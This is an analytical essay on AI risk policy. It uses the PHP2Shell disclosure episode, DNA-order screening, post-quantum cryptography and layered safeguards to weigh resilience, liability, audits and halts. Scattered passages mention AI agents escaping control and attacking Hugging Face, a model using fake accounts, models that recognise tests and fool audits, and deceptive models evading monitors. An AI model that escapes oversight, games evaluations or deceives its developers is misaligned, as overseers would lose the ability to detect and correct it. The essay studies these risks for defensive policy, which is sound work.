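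The foundation gave the fix privately to the biggest web hosts and software distributors so that they could protect their users as soon as it was released. This worked until 20 October, two days before the planned release, when the flaws' reference numbers began to circulate online. Calif then accidentally published a video of its attack, and copies spread after the firm deleted it. Early the next morning Chainguard, one of the distributors, released software containing the fix, which attackers could study while most users were still waiting for it (Greig (2026), in *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August*).

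Chainguard's chief executive, Dan Lorenc, said reports of attacks justified acting before the embargo ended. Barnes (2026), in *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo*, thinks those reports don't hold up. Amazon's records support Lorenc a little, since they show an attempt on one of Amazon's decoy servers on 17 October and several more early on the 21st, though Amazon could not tell whether they would have worked on real systems. Even so, Chainguard protected its own customers at some risk to everyone else.

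The foundation brought the release forward by a day, to 2 p.m. GMT on 21 October. French public administrations, the Dutch National Cyber Security Centre and the University of Vienna took websites offline until they could install it. Other operators spent the day working out whether they ran PHP, according to InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026). Cloudflare, which handles traffic for many websites, saw thousands of attempted attacks in the ten hours before the announcement, tens of thousands in the 45 minutes after it, and eventually millions (Poireault, *PHP2Shell Exploitation Attempt Detected Four Days Before Disclosure*, 2026).

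Very few of these are known to have succeeded. CrowdSec's *PHP2Shell in the Wild* (2026) reports no mass exploitation by 26 October, and no public attack that worked reliably on a standard installation. The security firm GreyNoise counted at least six successes. Another firm, Dream, described a more serious campaign in which a suspected Chinese attacker broke into 24 firewalls, mostly on 23 and 24 October. The attacker had found about 19,000 firewalls online, cut the list to 240, and concentrated on two with links to the American government (Greig, 2026, *Limited reports of PHP bug exploitation emerge*).

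*PHP2Shell postmortem* (Irei, 2026) raises the possibility that the industry overreacted to the PHP flaws. *PHP had a rough week for security* (Whittaker, 2026) concludes that the secrecy largely held and probably prevented many break-ins, but that defenders were also lucky because the flaws were hard to exploit. Whittaker's reading seems the fairest. The quiet week is poor evidence of overreaction, because the big hosts already had the fix and many worried operators had gone offline. It is also poor evidence that the same precautions would contain a flaw that was easier to exploit.

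### A race between repair and attack

A software patch protects only the operators who install it before an attacker reaches them. It also helps attackers, who can compare the old and new versions to find the flaw.

Suppose defenders get a model that is good at finding flaws six months before attackers get an equally good one. The defenders find a flaw on day 10 and release the repair 70 days later, on day 80, about as long as PHP's repair took after Calif's report. The attackers get their model on day 180 and would find the flaw with it on day 190. But if they can learn from the published repair, they might have a working attack by day 83.

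| Operator | Protected on | Exposed if attackers need their own model | Exposed if attackers learn from the repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large host that gets the repair early | Day 80 | Never | Never |
| Installs it after 30 days | Day 110 | Never | 27 days |
| Installs it after 200 days | Day 280 | 90 days | 197 days |

The six-month lead is enough for an operator who installs repairs within a month, unless attackers learn from the repair, in which case almost all of that lead disappears on the day of release. The three-day figure is invented, but Dream's attacker was breaking into firewalls two or three days after PHP's release.

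This is the argument for letting defenders use a powerful model first, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos, and for sending repairs privately to the hosts with the most customers. Neither measure helps the operators who are slowest to install repairs. PHP 8.1 and earlier no longer receive official fixes, and at least 758,000 internet addresses visibly run an unsupported version. Researchers at Cisco Talos estimated that roughly half of the vulnerable systems might never be repaired.

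Sometimes defenders have no head start on attackers. *PHP Readies Critical Security Updates to Patch Another RCE Flaw* (Arghire, 2026) reports that somebody disclosed another serious PHP flaw two days after the October release, and that the project was still preparing a fix on 19 November.

### Why it doesn't matter which AI the attacker uses

Dream found signs that the attacker had installed Anthropic's Claude Code and used two Chinese models, DeepSeek and Kimi. If Anthropic had spotted and closed the account, the attacker would still have had the other two. An updated firewall would have blocked this route whichever model the attacker used, even an open-weight model with its filters removed.

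Resilience is also easier to agree on. A bank manager who thinks talk of superintelligence is nonsense has the same reason to install a software update as one who worries about it, because the update is worth having even if the attacker uses no AI.

In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024), Jamie Bernardi, Gabriel Mukobi and colleagues argue that controlling who builds and gets AI becomes less feasible as the number of developers grows, and that such controls block good uses along with bad ones. They conclude that society should also reduce the harm that a given AI ability does once it has spread. They sort the ways of doing this into three groups: avoiding a harmful use, defending against it and remedying its effects. For example, the threat of prosecution might deter someone from attacking a hospital's computers, a software update might make the attack fail, and offline backups might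 let the hospital reopen the next morning.

The three can partly substitute for one another. A hospital that is slow to install updates can partly compensate with good backups, though backups won't make stolen patient records private again. Bernardi and colleagues present this as a complement to limits on AI itself, so a government could accept their framework and still require audits.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, go further in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to change society over decades, as electricity did, because organisations take a long time to adopt new technology. They want governments to prioritise resilience over nonproliferation, by which they mean policies, such as licensing or restrictions on open-weight models, that try to limit who has powerful AI.

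They argue that a model asked to write a persuasive marketing email has no information about whether the email will go to customers or to fraud victims. The email provider is better placed to stop the fraud because it can see that a stranger has sent the email to ten thousand people with a suspicious link. They also argue that nonproliferation has to succeed everywhere, which becomes harder as training gets cheaper, and that it makes society brittle by concentrating AI in a few companies whose failures would then affect everybody.

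The PHP episode supports much of this. Nobody could have kept all three of that attacker's models out of reach, and the effective defence was in PHP. But the slow adoption of technology that Narayanan and Kapoor describe is worrying in one respect, because it applies to defences too. A hospital that takes years to adopt a new technology will probably be slow to adopt new protections, while a criminal can try a new model the day it comes out without anyone's approval.

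It is also a reason to use both policies, because slow organisations need the time that restrictions can give them. Giving defenders a model first is a mild and temporary form of nonproliferation, and PHP's repair depended on ten weeks of secrecy.

### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

Someone who wants to build a virus from its genetic sequence normally has to order the DNA from a supplier, which receives the sequence as a text file, makes the DNA and posts it. A supplier that screens its orders compares each one with the sequences of dangerous viruses, bacteria and toxins. If something matches, staff review the order and check who the customer is and why they want the DNA. Screening works the same way whether the customer got the sequence from a chatbot, an open-weight model or a library.

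The rules on screening orders for synthetic DNA have been weak. A 2024 White House framework told researchers with federal funding to buy only from suppliers that screen orders, but it did not cover anyone spending private money. In May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to replace the framework within 90 days, and they missed the deadline. Britain issued voluntary guidance in 2024, and the European Commission proposed binding rules in December 2025.

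Some suppliers that do screen still let dangerous orders through. In a test that became public in 2024, Rey Edison, Shay Toner and Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology ordered disguised fragments of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 suppliers, and 36 sent them. Having fragments is far from having a virus, as the novices in the Boston laboratory trial found with much easier material. But suppliers are supposed to catch the attempt before it depends on the buyer's skill. This is difficult partly because each supplier sees only its own orders, so a buyer can divide a suspicious purchase among several. Laboratories can also buy machines that make DNA on the bench, and then nobody screens the sequence unless the machine does.

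AI adds another gap, because it can redesign a toxin so that its sequence no longer resembles the one on the list. In *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (2025), Bruce Wittmann, Tessa Alexanian and colleagues found that screening software missed many proteins redesigned this way. They told the software's makers privately and published only after several makers had improved their products, which then caught about 97% of the variants that seemed most likely to work. Nobody made the proteins, so it is unknown how many would have been toxic. The procedure was the same as with PHP but went more smoothly, probably because only a handful of organisations had to install the fix.

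That small number makes screening one of the more promising defences here. A government could require every DNA supplier and every maker of benchtop machines to screen, and could test them with disguised orders, whereas it can't make every website owner competent. Suppliers in countries without such a law would remain a problem.

### Replacing the internet's encryption

Much of the encryption that protects bank transfers and private messages relies on mathematical problems that ordinary computers would take too long to solve. A large enough quantum computer could solve some of them. NIST, the American standards agency, therefore published replacements, called post-quantum standards, in 2024. The White House had already set 2035 as the target for government systems to switch, in a 2022 memorandum.

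The timetable for switching to new cryptographic standards began to look slow on 5 December 2026, when Anthropic and OpenAI announced in *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* that their unreleased models had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography now in use. The companies did not name the algorithms or publish the methods. They said the public faced no immediate threat and the new standards were unaffected, but both moved their own switch up to the first half of 2027. The Record reported in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* that the National Security Agency had already urged operators of the most sensitive American networks to "immediately accelerate" their switch.

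This is the PHP race on a larger scale. Keeping the methods secret gives everyone else time to switch, but two companies reached such results independently, so a third probably could. Being late also does more harm than it did with PHP, because a spy can record encrypted messages today and read them once a method becomes available. No later update will protect those copies.

The new standards may also need replacing. In November Anthropic published an attack, found by one of its models, on certain problems from the branch of mathematics behind the main post-quantum standards. A panel of cryptographers, the Cryptography Incident Review Group, judged that the attack does not break those standards, expected it to improve, and advised continuing the move to them. Organisations already rewriting their systems should probably make the encryption easy to replace, so that the next change takes weeks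 instead of years.

### Where defence falls short

Some attacks take far fewer resources than any defence against them. Once somebody has written a fix for PHP, copying it to another million servers takes almost no work. But a vaccine against a new virus takes months to develop and make, and then somebody has to give it to each person. Resilience is therefore a better answer to cyberattacks than to pandemics, and more of the effort in biology should go into preventing the release of a virus.

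Even in software, an attacker needs only one way in. If a company runs 20 programs and each has a 99% chance of being up to date, there is still an 18% chance that at least one is not. Backups and internal barriers matter because they limit what an intruder can do after getting past the first defence.

Responsibility is also spread over millions of organisations, many with no security staff. It helps a good deal to move the work to the few that can do it for everyone, as the foundation did when it went to the largest hosts first. Funding has the same problem, because businesses everywhere rely on PHP but each can leave the donating to others. Meanwhile, AI has increased the workload. Between 1 July and late October, PHP's security team published 15 flaws and dealt with more than 100 reports that were invalid, duplicates or impossible to reproduce. The German government's Sovereign Tech Agency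 paid for the 2024 audit that led to the first signs of trouble. More public funding of this kind looks like good value, given how many public bodies had to take their websites down in October.

Hurried repairs can cause new failures. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. The Associated Press's *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* reports that, after a run of outages in November 2026, the American director of national intelligence attributed one at the National Security Agency to the rush to patch flaws that AI had found. There was no evidence that the other outages had the same cause. Installing an update on a few machines first catches many such mistakes but causes some delay. Too much caution can also leave systems exposed. PHP's developers left a dangerous flaw in place for two years, partly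 because they feared shipping the wrong repair.

Resilience gives only limited protection against loss of control. Up-to-date servers keep out escaped agents as well as criminals, and better defences at Hugging Face might have stopped OpenAI's agents in July. But an agent can also work through people, as Claude Mythos 5 did with its fake accounts, and software updates don't prevent that. An AI that a company has trusted with its internal systems doesn't need to break in. Bernardi and colleagues apply their framework to societies that hand too many decisions to AI, where part of the defence is making sure people can take those decisions back. That would be little use against a system that could find new weaknesses faster than anyone could repair them.

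## How the safeguards compare and work together

Society's own defences can stop an attacker whom no filter would catch, but they do little about a misaligned model that a company has already let into its systems. The other safeguards also miss some threats. The table rates all eight safeguards on the six criteria, as governments and companies use or propose them today. Nobody has measured most of these qualities, so the ratings are judgements.

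| Safeguard | Harm it could prevent | Reach | Compliance | When it acts | Main drawback | Easy to undo? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure and incident reports | Small alone | Frontier developers | Hard to check | Mostly after harm | Reasons to hide or promise less | Yes |
| Outside audits | Medium | Mostly volunteers until 2028 | Good for procedures, poor for hidden behaviour | Before and after release | False reassurance | Yes |
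| Regulators who can stop a model | Large | Any model sold in the EU | Heavy fines, not yet used | Before or after harm | Delay and capture | Partly |
| Technical limits | Large for misuse | Closed models | Outsiders can test it | During use | Blocks honest specialists | Yes |
| Company stop rules | Large | One company at a time | The company judges itself | Before harm | Lost ground to rivals | Too easily |
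| Liability | Medium | Companies that victims can identify and that can pay | Courts enforce it | After harm, with some effect before | Slow and costly | Partly |
| Chip limits and bans | Very large | Anyone who needs many chips | Chips leak, and nobody has tried a ban | Before training | Lost benefits, state power | Hard |
| Society's defences | Large for hacking, smaller for pandemics | Any attacker | Uneven across millions of organisations | Before, during and after an attack | Cost and hurried repairs | Yes |

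Disclosure rates low on harm prevented because a report prevents no harm until somebody acts on it. Regulators rate high only on the assumption that they will use their powers, which the European Commission had not done by early December.

Technical limits are the easiest to check from outside. FAR.AI needed only $58 to show that one leading model's limits did not hold, but outsiders cannot tell whether a company has reported every incident. One weakness of company stop rules is that they are easy to undo. Anthropic made an unconditional promise to pause and dropped it within three years.

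The effects of chip limits are hard to reverse because the limits encourage China to build its own chip industry, which would still exist after the United States lifted them.

### Harms that most safeguards miss

A second table shows which kinds of harm each safeguard addresses.

| Safeguard | Misuse | Accidents | Loss of control | Concentrated power | Unemployment | False information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
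| Disclosure and incident reports | Some | Little | Some | Little | None | Little |
| Outside audits | Some | Some | Some | Little | None | Little |
| Regulators who can stop a model | Strong | Some | Some | Little | None | Some |
| Technical limits | Strong | Some | Little | None | None | Some |
| Company stop rules | Some | Little | Some | None | None | Little |
| Liability | Some | Strong | Little | None | None | Some |
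| Chip limits and bans | Some | Little | Strong if enforced | Could help or hurt | Delay only | Little |
| Society's defences | Strong | Some | Little | Little | Some | Some |

Liability is well suited to accidents because a chatbot's logs often record what advice it gave, and the company can usually afford the damages. A ban could either reduce or worsen the concentration of power, because it would restrain companies but strengthen a few governments. Barnett and Scher (2025) favour a worldwide halt in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, but they see a medium risk that the world would get stuck with a harmful political order under it.

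The gaps on the right of the table also appear in American policy. *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) examined 684 federal laws, bills, orders and other documents about AI. It counted how many mentioned each risk, and how many of those described measures against it in detail.

| Risk | Documents that mention it | Documents that treat it in detail |
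|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks and weapons | 112 | 48 |
| False or misleading information | 91 | 25 |
| Inequality and worse jobs | 36 | 7 |
| Concentration of power | 21 | 1 |

The experts surveyed by Saeri and colleagues put the chance of catastrophe from concentrated power almost as high as the chance from weapons and cyberattacks, but far fewer of the federal documents address it. These counts exaggerate the gap because the collection mostly leaves out general laws that also apply to AI companies, such as those on competition and employment. The collection also includes bills that never passed. More documents address false information than the table suggests, since another 130, some of which the table probably already counts, mention deliberate disinformation, surveillance or mass influence.

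Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that layers of safeguards mainly address accidents, malfunctions and malicious use, and may do less about broad social risks. One reason is that most safeguards work by interrupting a specific event. If a thousand firms each replace ten clerks with AI, 10,000 people lose their jobs even though no model has misbehaved and no company has broken a rule, so an auditor would have nothing to report.

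Bengio and colleagues mention other policies that can help those clerks, including unemployment insurance, retraining and early monitoring of which occupations are at risk. For false information, they list media literacy, labels on synthetic content and legal liability for people who spread such content without saying it is synthetic. Governments know how to run most of these programmes, but the programmes are largely untested against harm from AI.

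### What each safeguard needs from the others

An auditor needs access to the developer and a standard to judge it by. A regulator must know about a danger before it can order anyone to stop. People who sue need evidence, and in the Tumbler Ridge cases OpenAI held most of it. A ban works only if someone can detect violations.

Suppose an auditor gets the records it needs in 80% of cases and recognises the danger in 70% of those, and the regulator acts on half of its warnings. The audit then leads to action in 28% of cases:

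**0.8 × 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.28**

Training auditors to recognise 90% of dangers would raise this to 36%, while persuading the regulator to act on 90% of warnings would raise it to about 50%. A country with decent auditors and a timid regulator should therefore improve the regulator first, even though better audits might be more popular.

Bans have the most demanding requirements. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) considers how an international body of inspectors could check that nobody was doing forbidden research. It points out that some research would undermine these checks. For example, if developers learned to train a large model across many scattered computers, inspectors could no longer rely on finding big data centres. Governments might therefore have to restrict research into this kind of training too.

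Inspectors also can't stop a country that breaks an agreement openly. Scher and colleagues propose responding first with diplomacy and economic sanctions. They also propose introducing their agreement for a halt in stages, starting with transparency and confidence-building measures, as arms control treaties have often done.

A power to shut AI down depends on society's defences. If a country's hospitals and power grid come to rely on a model, a regulator may hesitate to switch it off even when it is dangerous. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) therefore recommends that societies prepare for the harm that a shutdown would cause. It calls such preparation "highly tractable" compared with slowing AI down. That may be optimistic, given how many organisations fail to install software updates. Still, a regulator's threat to shut down a model is much more believable if hospitals can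 work for a week without AI.

The other safeguards depend most on reliable information from inside developers and a public authority able to act on it. The November 2024 survey of experts supports the first. *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues, 2024) draws eight priority measures from the survey's results, five of which produce or check information: outside audits, incident reports, whistleblower protections, risk assessments before release, and outside checks on how companies test. The survey provides less evidence about the authority, because it assumed the authority would be competent.

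Some safeguards work without those two. A hospital can keep offline backups without knowing what happens inside OpenAI, and a DNA supplier can screen orders without help from an AI auditor.

Safeguards also have to work together in an emergency. In *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, Mengesha (2026) argues that developers' policies concentrate on preventing harm and say too little about what everyone should do when prevention fails. In a crisis, developers, cloud companies, power companies and officials could be having their first serious conversation while the damage is spreading.

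Mengesha proposes a public registry of emergency plans. An independent panel would write the scenarios, and each organisation would say in advance what would make it act, what it would do and what resources it had set aside. The organisation might also post a bond that it would lose if it failed to act. Filing a plan guarantees nothing, but officials could compare the plans in an afternoon's drill and find, for example, that two organisations each expected the other to cut off an escaped agent's internet access.

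### How much protection layers add

Bengio and colleagues compare layered defence to combining vaccines, masks and hand washing. None of these fully prevents infection, but together they reduce it a great deal. They also illustrate the idea with slices of Swiss cheese, where harm gets through only if the holes in all the slices line up.

If three safeguards each miss 10% of dangerous cases and fail independently, together they miss 1 case in 1,000:

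**0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001**

Independence means that one safeguard's failure doesn't make another's more likely. Now suppose that in 5% of cases a single cause defeats all three. Each safeguard still misses 10% overall, so in the remaining 95% of cases it misses about 5.26%. Together they miss:

**0.05 + 0.95 × 0.0526³ ≈ 0.0501**

That is about 1 case in 20, or fifty times as many as before, although no individual safeguard is worse. Adding a fourth safeguard with the same weakness would only reduce the figure from 5.01% to 5.00%, while halving the shared cause would cut it to about 2.5%.

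Engineers call this a common-cause failure. *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (2026), which draws lessons from the Large Hadron Collider, gives a similar calculation for two barriers. It recommends barriers that rely on different technologies, signals or power supplies, so one fault is less likely to disable both.

AI safeguards can fail together for several reasons. One is that many rely on what the developer chooses to record and reveal. If OpenAI missed the signs that its agents were escaping before the attack on Hugging Face, an auditor reading its records or a regulator asking for documents might have missed them too.

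Competition can also weaken several safeguards at once. A developer in a hurry may shorten its tests, relax its stop rules and lobby against new laws. Its government may avoid restricting it because it wants the company to beat China.

A model that recognises when it is being tested could pass its developer's threshold checks, an outside audit and the EU's own evaluation. Those three passes would look like strong evidence of safety, even though all three checks had failed for the same reason.

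Using AI to check AI may create another shared weakness. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes an experiment by Knight and Leveson, who had people write separate programs to the same specification. The programs failed on the same inputs far more often than if their errors had been independent, because people with similar training make similar mistakes. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus later repeated the experiment with 48 programs written by AI coding agents and again found many shared failures. Other research found that the errors of different AI models become more alike as the models become more capable. OpenAI relies partly on AI monitors to watch its agents, so it should probably test whether the monitors and agents miss the same things.

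### Shared failures among alignment techniques

*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) looks for shared weaknesses among seven ways of making AI models follow human intentions. In its extreme opening example, ten techniques that each fail 10% of the time would all fail together once in ten billion cases if their failures were independent, but would be no better than one technique if they always failed in the same cases.

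They then judged each technique against seven conditions that might make it fail. In one, a model learns early to pretend to share its developers' aims. In another, checking a model's answer is about as hard as producing it, so the people or AI systems rating the answers can't tell good from bad.

The three cheapest techniques share five of the seven weaknesses. One trains a model on ratings from people, another uses ratings from an AI system, and the third has a weaker supervisor teach a stronger model. All three start with an ordinary pretrained model and depend on a person or an AI system to judge its answers. A company that used all three would therefore have much less protection than it would from three techniques with different weaknesses.

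Two less common techniques, AI debate and representation engineering, complement each other better. In AI debate, two systems argue opposite sides before a human judge, which could expose a deceptive model but might fail if the systems colluded. Representation engineering reads and alters a model's internal activity, so it doesn't depend on two systems competing, but a model that had learned early on to deceive might fool it. Both might still fail if a model behaved well in training but differently elsewhere. Of the seven techniques in the analysis, only a proposed "Scientist AI", which would explain the world without pursuing goals, is judged to avoid that weakness. But it would probably be less capable, which gives companies a reason not to build it.

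Dung and Mai call their analysis exploratory. They reasoned about the techniques without running experiments, and they left out monitoring, testing and laws. Some of their judgements will probably turn out to be wrong, but their main practical point doesn't depend on the details. Adding a mediocre safeguard with different weaknesses can help more than adding a good one that shares the weaknesses of those already in place.

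Suppose an existing safeguard misses 10% of cases. If a company adds one that misses only 5%, all of them cases that the first also misses, the pair misses 5%. If it instead adds one that misses 30% but fails independently of the first, the pair misses 3%. The second option is better even though the added safeguard misses six times as many cases by itself.

This favours evidence that doesn't come from the developer, such as victims' complaints, cloud companies' records and whistleblowers' warnings. It also favours society's own defences, such as DNA screening, which can work even if a company hid its test results, rushed its release and trained a model that recognised every test.

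### Five views of what should come first

Governments have limited money and attention, so they can't build every layer at once. People disagree about where to start largely because they make different assumptions about the danger.

One argument for starting with information is that every other plan needs it. Narayanan and Kapoor make reducing uncertainty a leading goal of policy in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*. Reporting duties are also cheap and easy to repeal. But starting with information assumes that there will be enough warning to learn from. Suppose a government needs to see five incidents before it passes a good law. If 1 incident in 100 is an irreversible catastrophe, the chance that those five include at least one is about 5%. If 1 incident in 5 is a catastrophe, the chance rises to 67%, and the government should act before it has the evidence.

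*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, proposes keeping dangerous AI away from criminals and terrorists by tracking chips, guarding models' parameters against theft and building safeguards into the models. This approach is attractive because a few companies might be able to prevent harm that millions of hospitals, banks and websites can't. It works best if few people can build dangerous systems.

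Helen Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, argues that the number will grow, because reaching a given level of ability keeps getting cheaper even as the best models get more expensive to train. If the cost falls by two-thirds each year, as in the earlier chip example, a dangerous ability that costs $100 million today will cost about $1.2 million in four years. A government trying to keep it from terrorists would have to watch more and more people. Toner accepts that chip controls can still limit who builds the most advanced models.

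Resilience looks better as the number of developers grows. Suppose controls at the source remove 90% of the danger from the developers they cover, while resilience, through better defences, removes 40% of all danger, whoever built the model. The controls do more if the covered developers account for more than 44% of the danger (0.4 ÷ 0.9). If those developers account for a third of it, the controls remove 30% of all danger, and resilience should come first.

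Kapoor and Narayanan make a strong case for resilience in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*. They note that automated tools for finding software flaws outperformed people for years and were free to download. Society didn't ban these tools, and defenders came to use them routinely. A policy that relies on keeping AI scarce could fail after one discovery that made training cheap. This order assumes that people can recover from an attack. Barnett and Scher doubt that for biological weapons, which they think are much easier to make than to defend against.

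Toner prefers a policy that combines the two approaches. It treats the months before a dangerous ability becomes widely available as an "adaptation buffer" and would use modest restrictions to lengthen that period while defenders prepare. But the buffer can be shorter than the time it takes to pass a law. Open-weight models are only months behind closed ones at hacking, and Hung and colleagues found a federal measure that took 664 days to go from proposal to law. Legislators would therefore have to start work when researchers forecast an ability, long before anyone released it. Toner concedes that very fast progress could defeat this strategy, and does not apply it to AI systems that escape human control.

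Supporters of liability can answer that it doesn't require such foresight from legislators, because a company that expects to pay for any damage has its own reason to look for the danger. Putting liability first works if victims can trace the harm and money can make up for most of it. If either condition fails, as it probably would in a pandemic, regulation should come first.

A halt appeals most to people who think the world might not recover from the first serious failure. Barnett and Scher compare four paths and rate the risks of losing control, misuse and war as low under a coordinated halt, but rate losing control and misuse as high if governments continue to regulate lightly. They give no probabilities, and they already favour a halt. They admit that it would be hard to carry out, might last decades and would not be a complete strategy. If failures turned out to be small and recoverable,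 a halt would probably rank last, because it gives up the most benefits.

The proposal to build an "Off Switch" first is easier to accept. The switch would consist of the inspectors, laws and technology that countries would need to stop dangerous development together if they ever decided to. Someone who expects never to use it could still support it as insurance, though some parts of it could be abused as soon as they existed.

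### What a weak state can manage

The best starting point also depends on what a government can do well. A halt needs inspectors that rival countries trust. Controls at the source need a few expert agencies, while resilience needs ordinary competence in thousands of places, from legislatures to water companies. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the American government isn't known for this kind of work. They think this is partly why dramatic restrictions on AI companies are tempting, since a president can impose some of them alone.

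A country with weak agencies but good courts might therefore start with liability and with defences that a few private organisations can provide for everyone, such as DNA screening. A country with a capable regulator could reasonably give it more power to stop releases. Capable officials would make nearly every safeguard work better, so hiring them early makes sense under any of these views.

Governments don't know how many people will soon be able to build dangerous systems, or how much warning to expect. Mengesha suggests robust decision making, which means testing policies against hundreds of possible futures to find one that does tolerably well in most of them. In the earlier example, source controls remove 90% of the danger if they cover every dangerous developer, and 30% if they cover only the developers responsible for a third of the danger. Resilience removes 40% either way. If the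 two fail independently, using both removes 94% in the first case and 58% in the second.

A government that can afford both source controls and defences should start on both early. Source controls lose value each year as training gets cheaper, and hospitals and water companies will take years to improve their defences.
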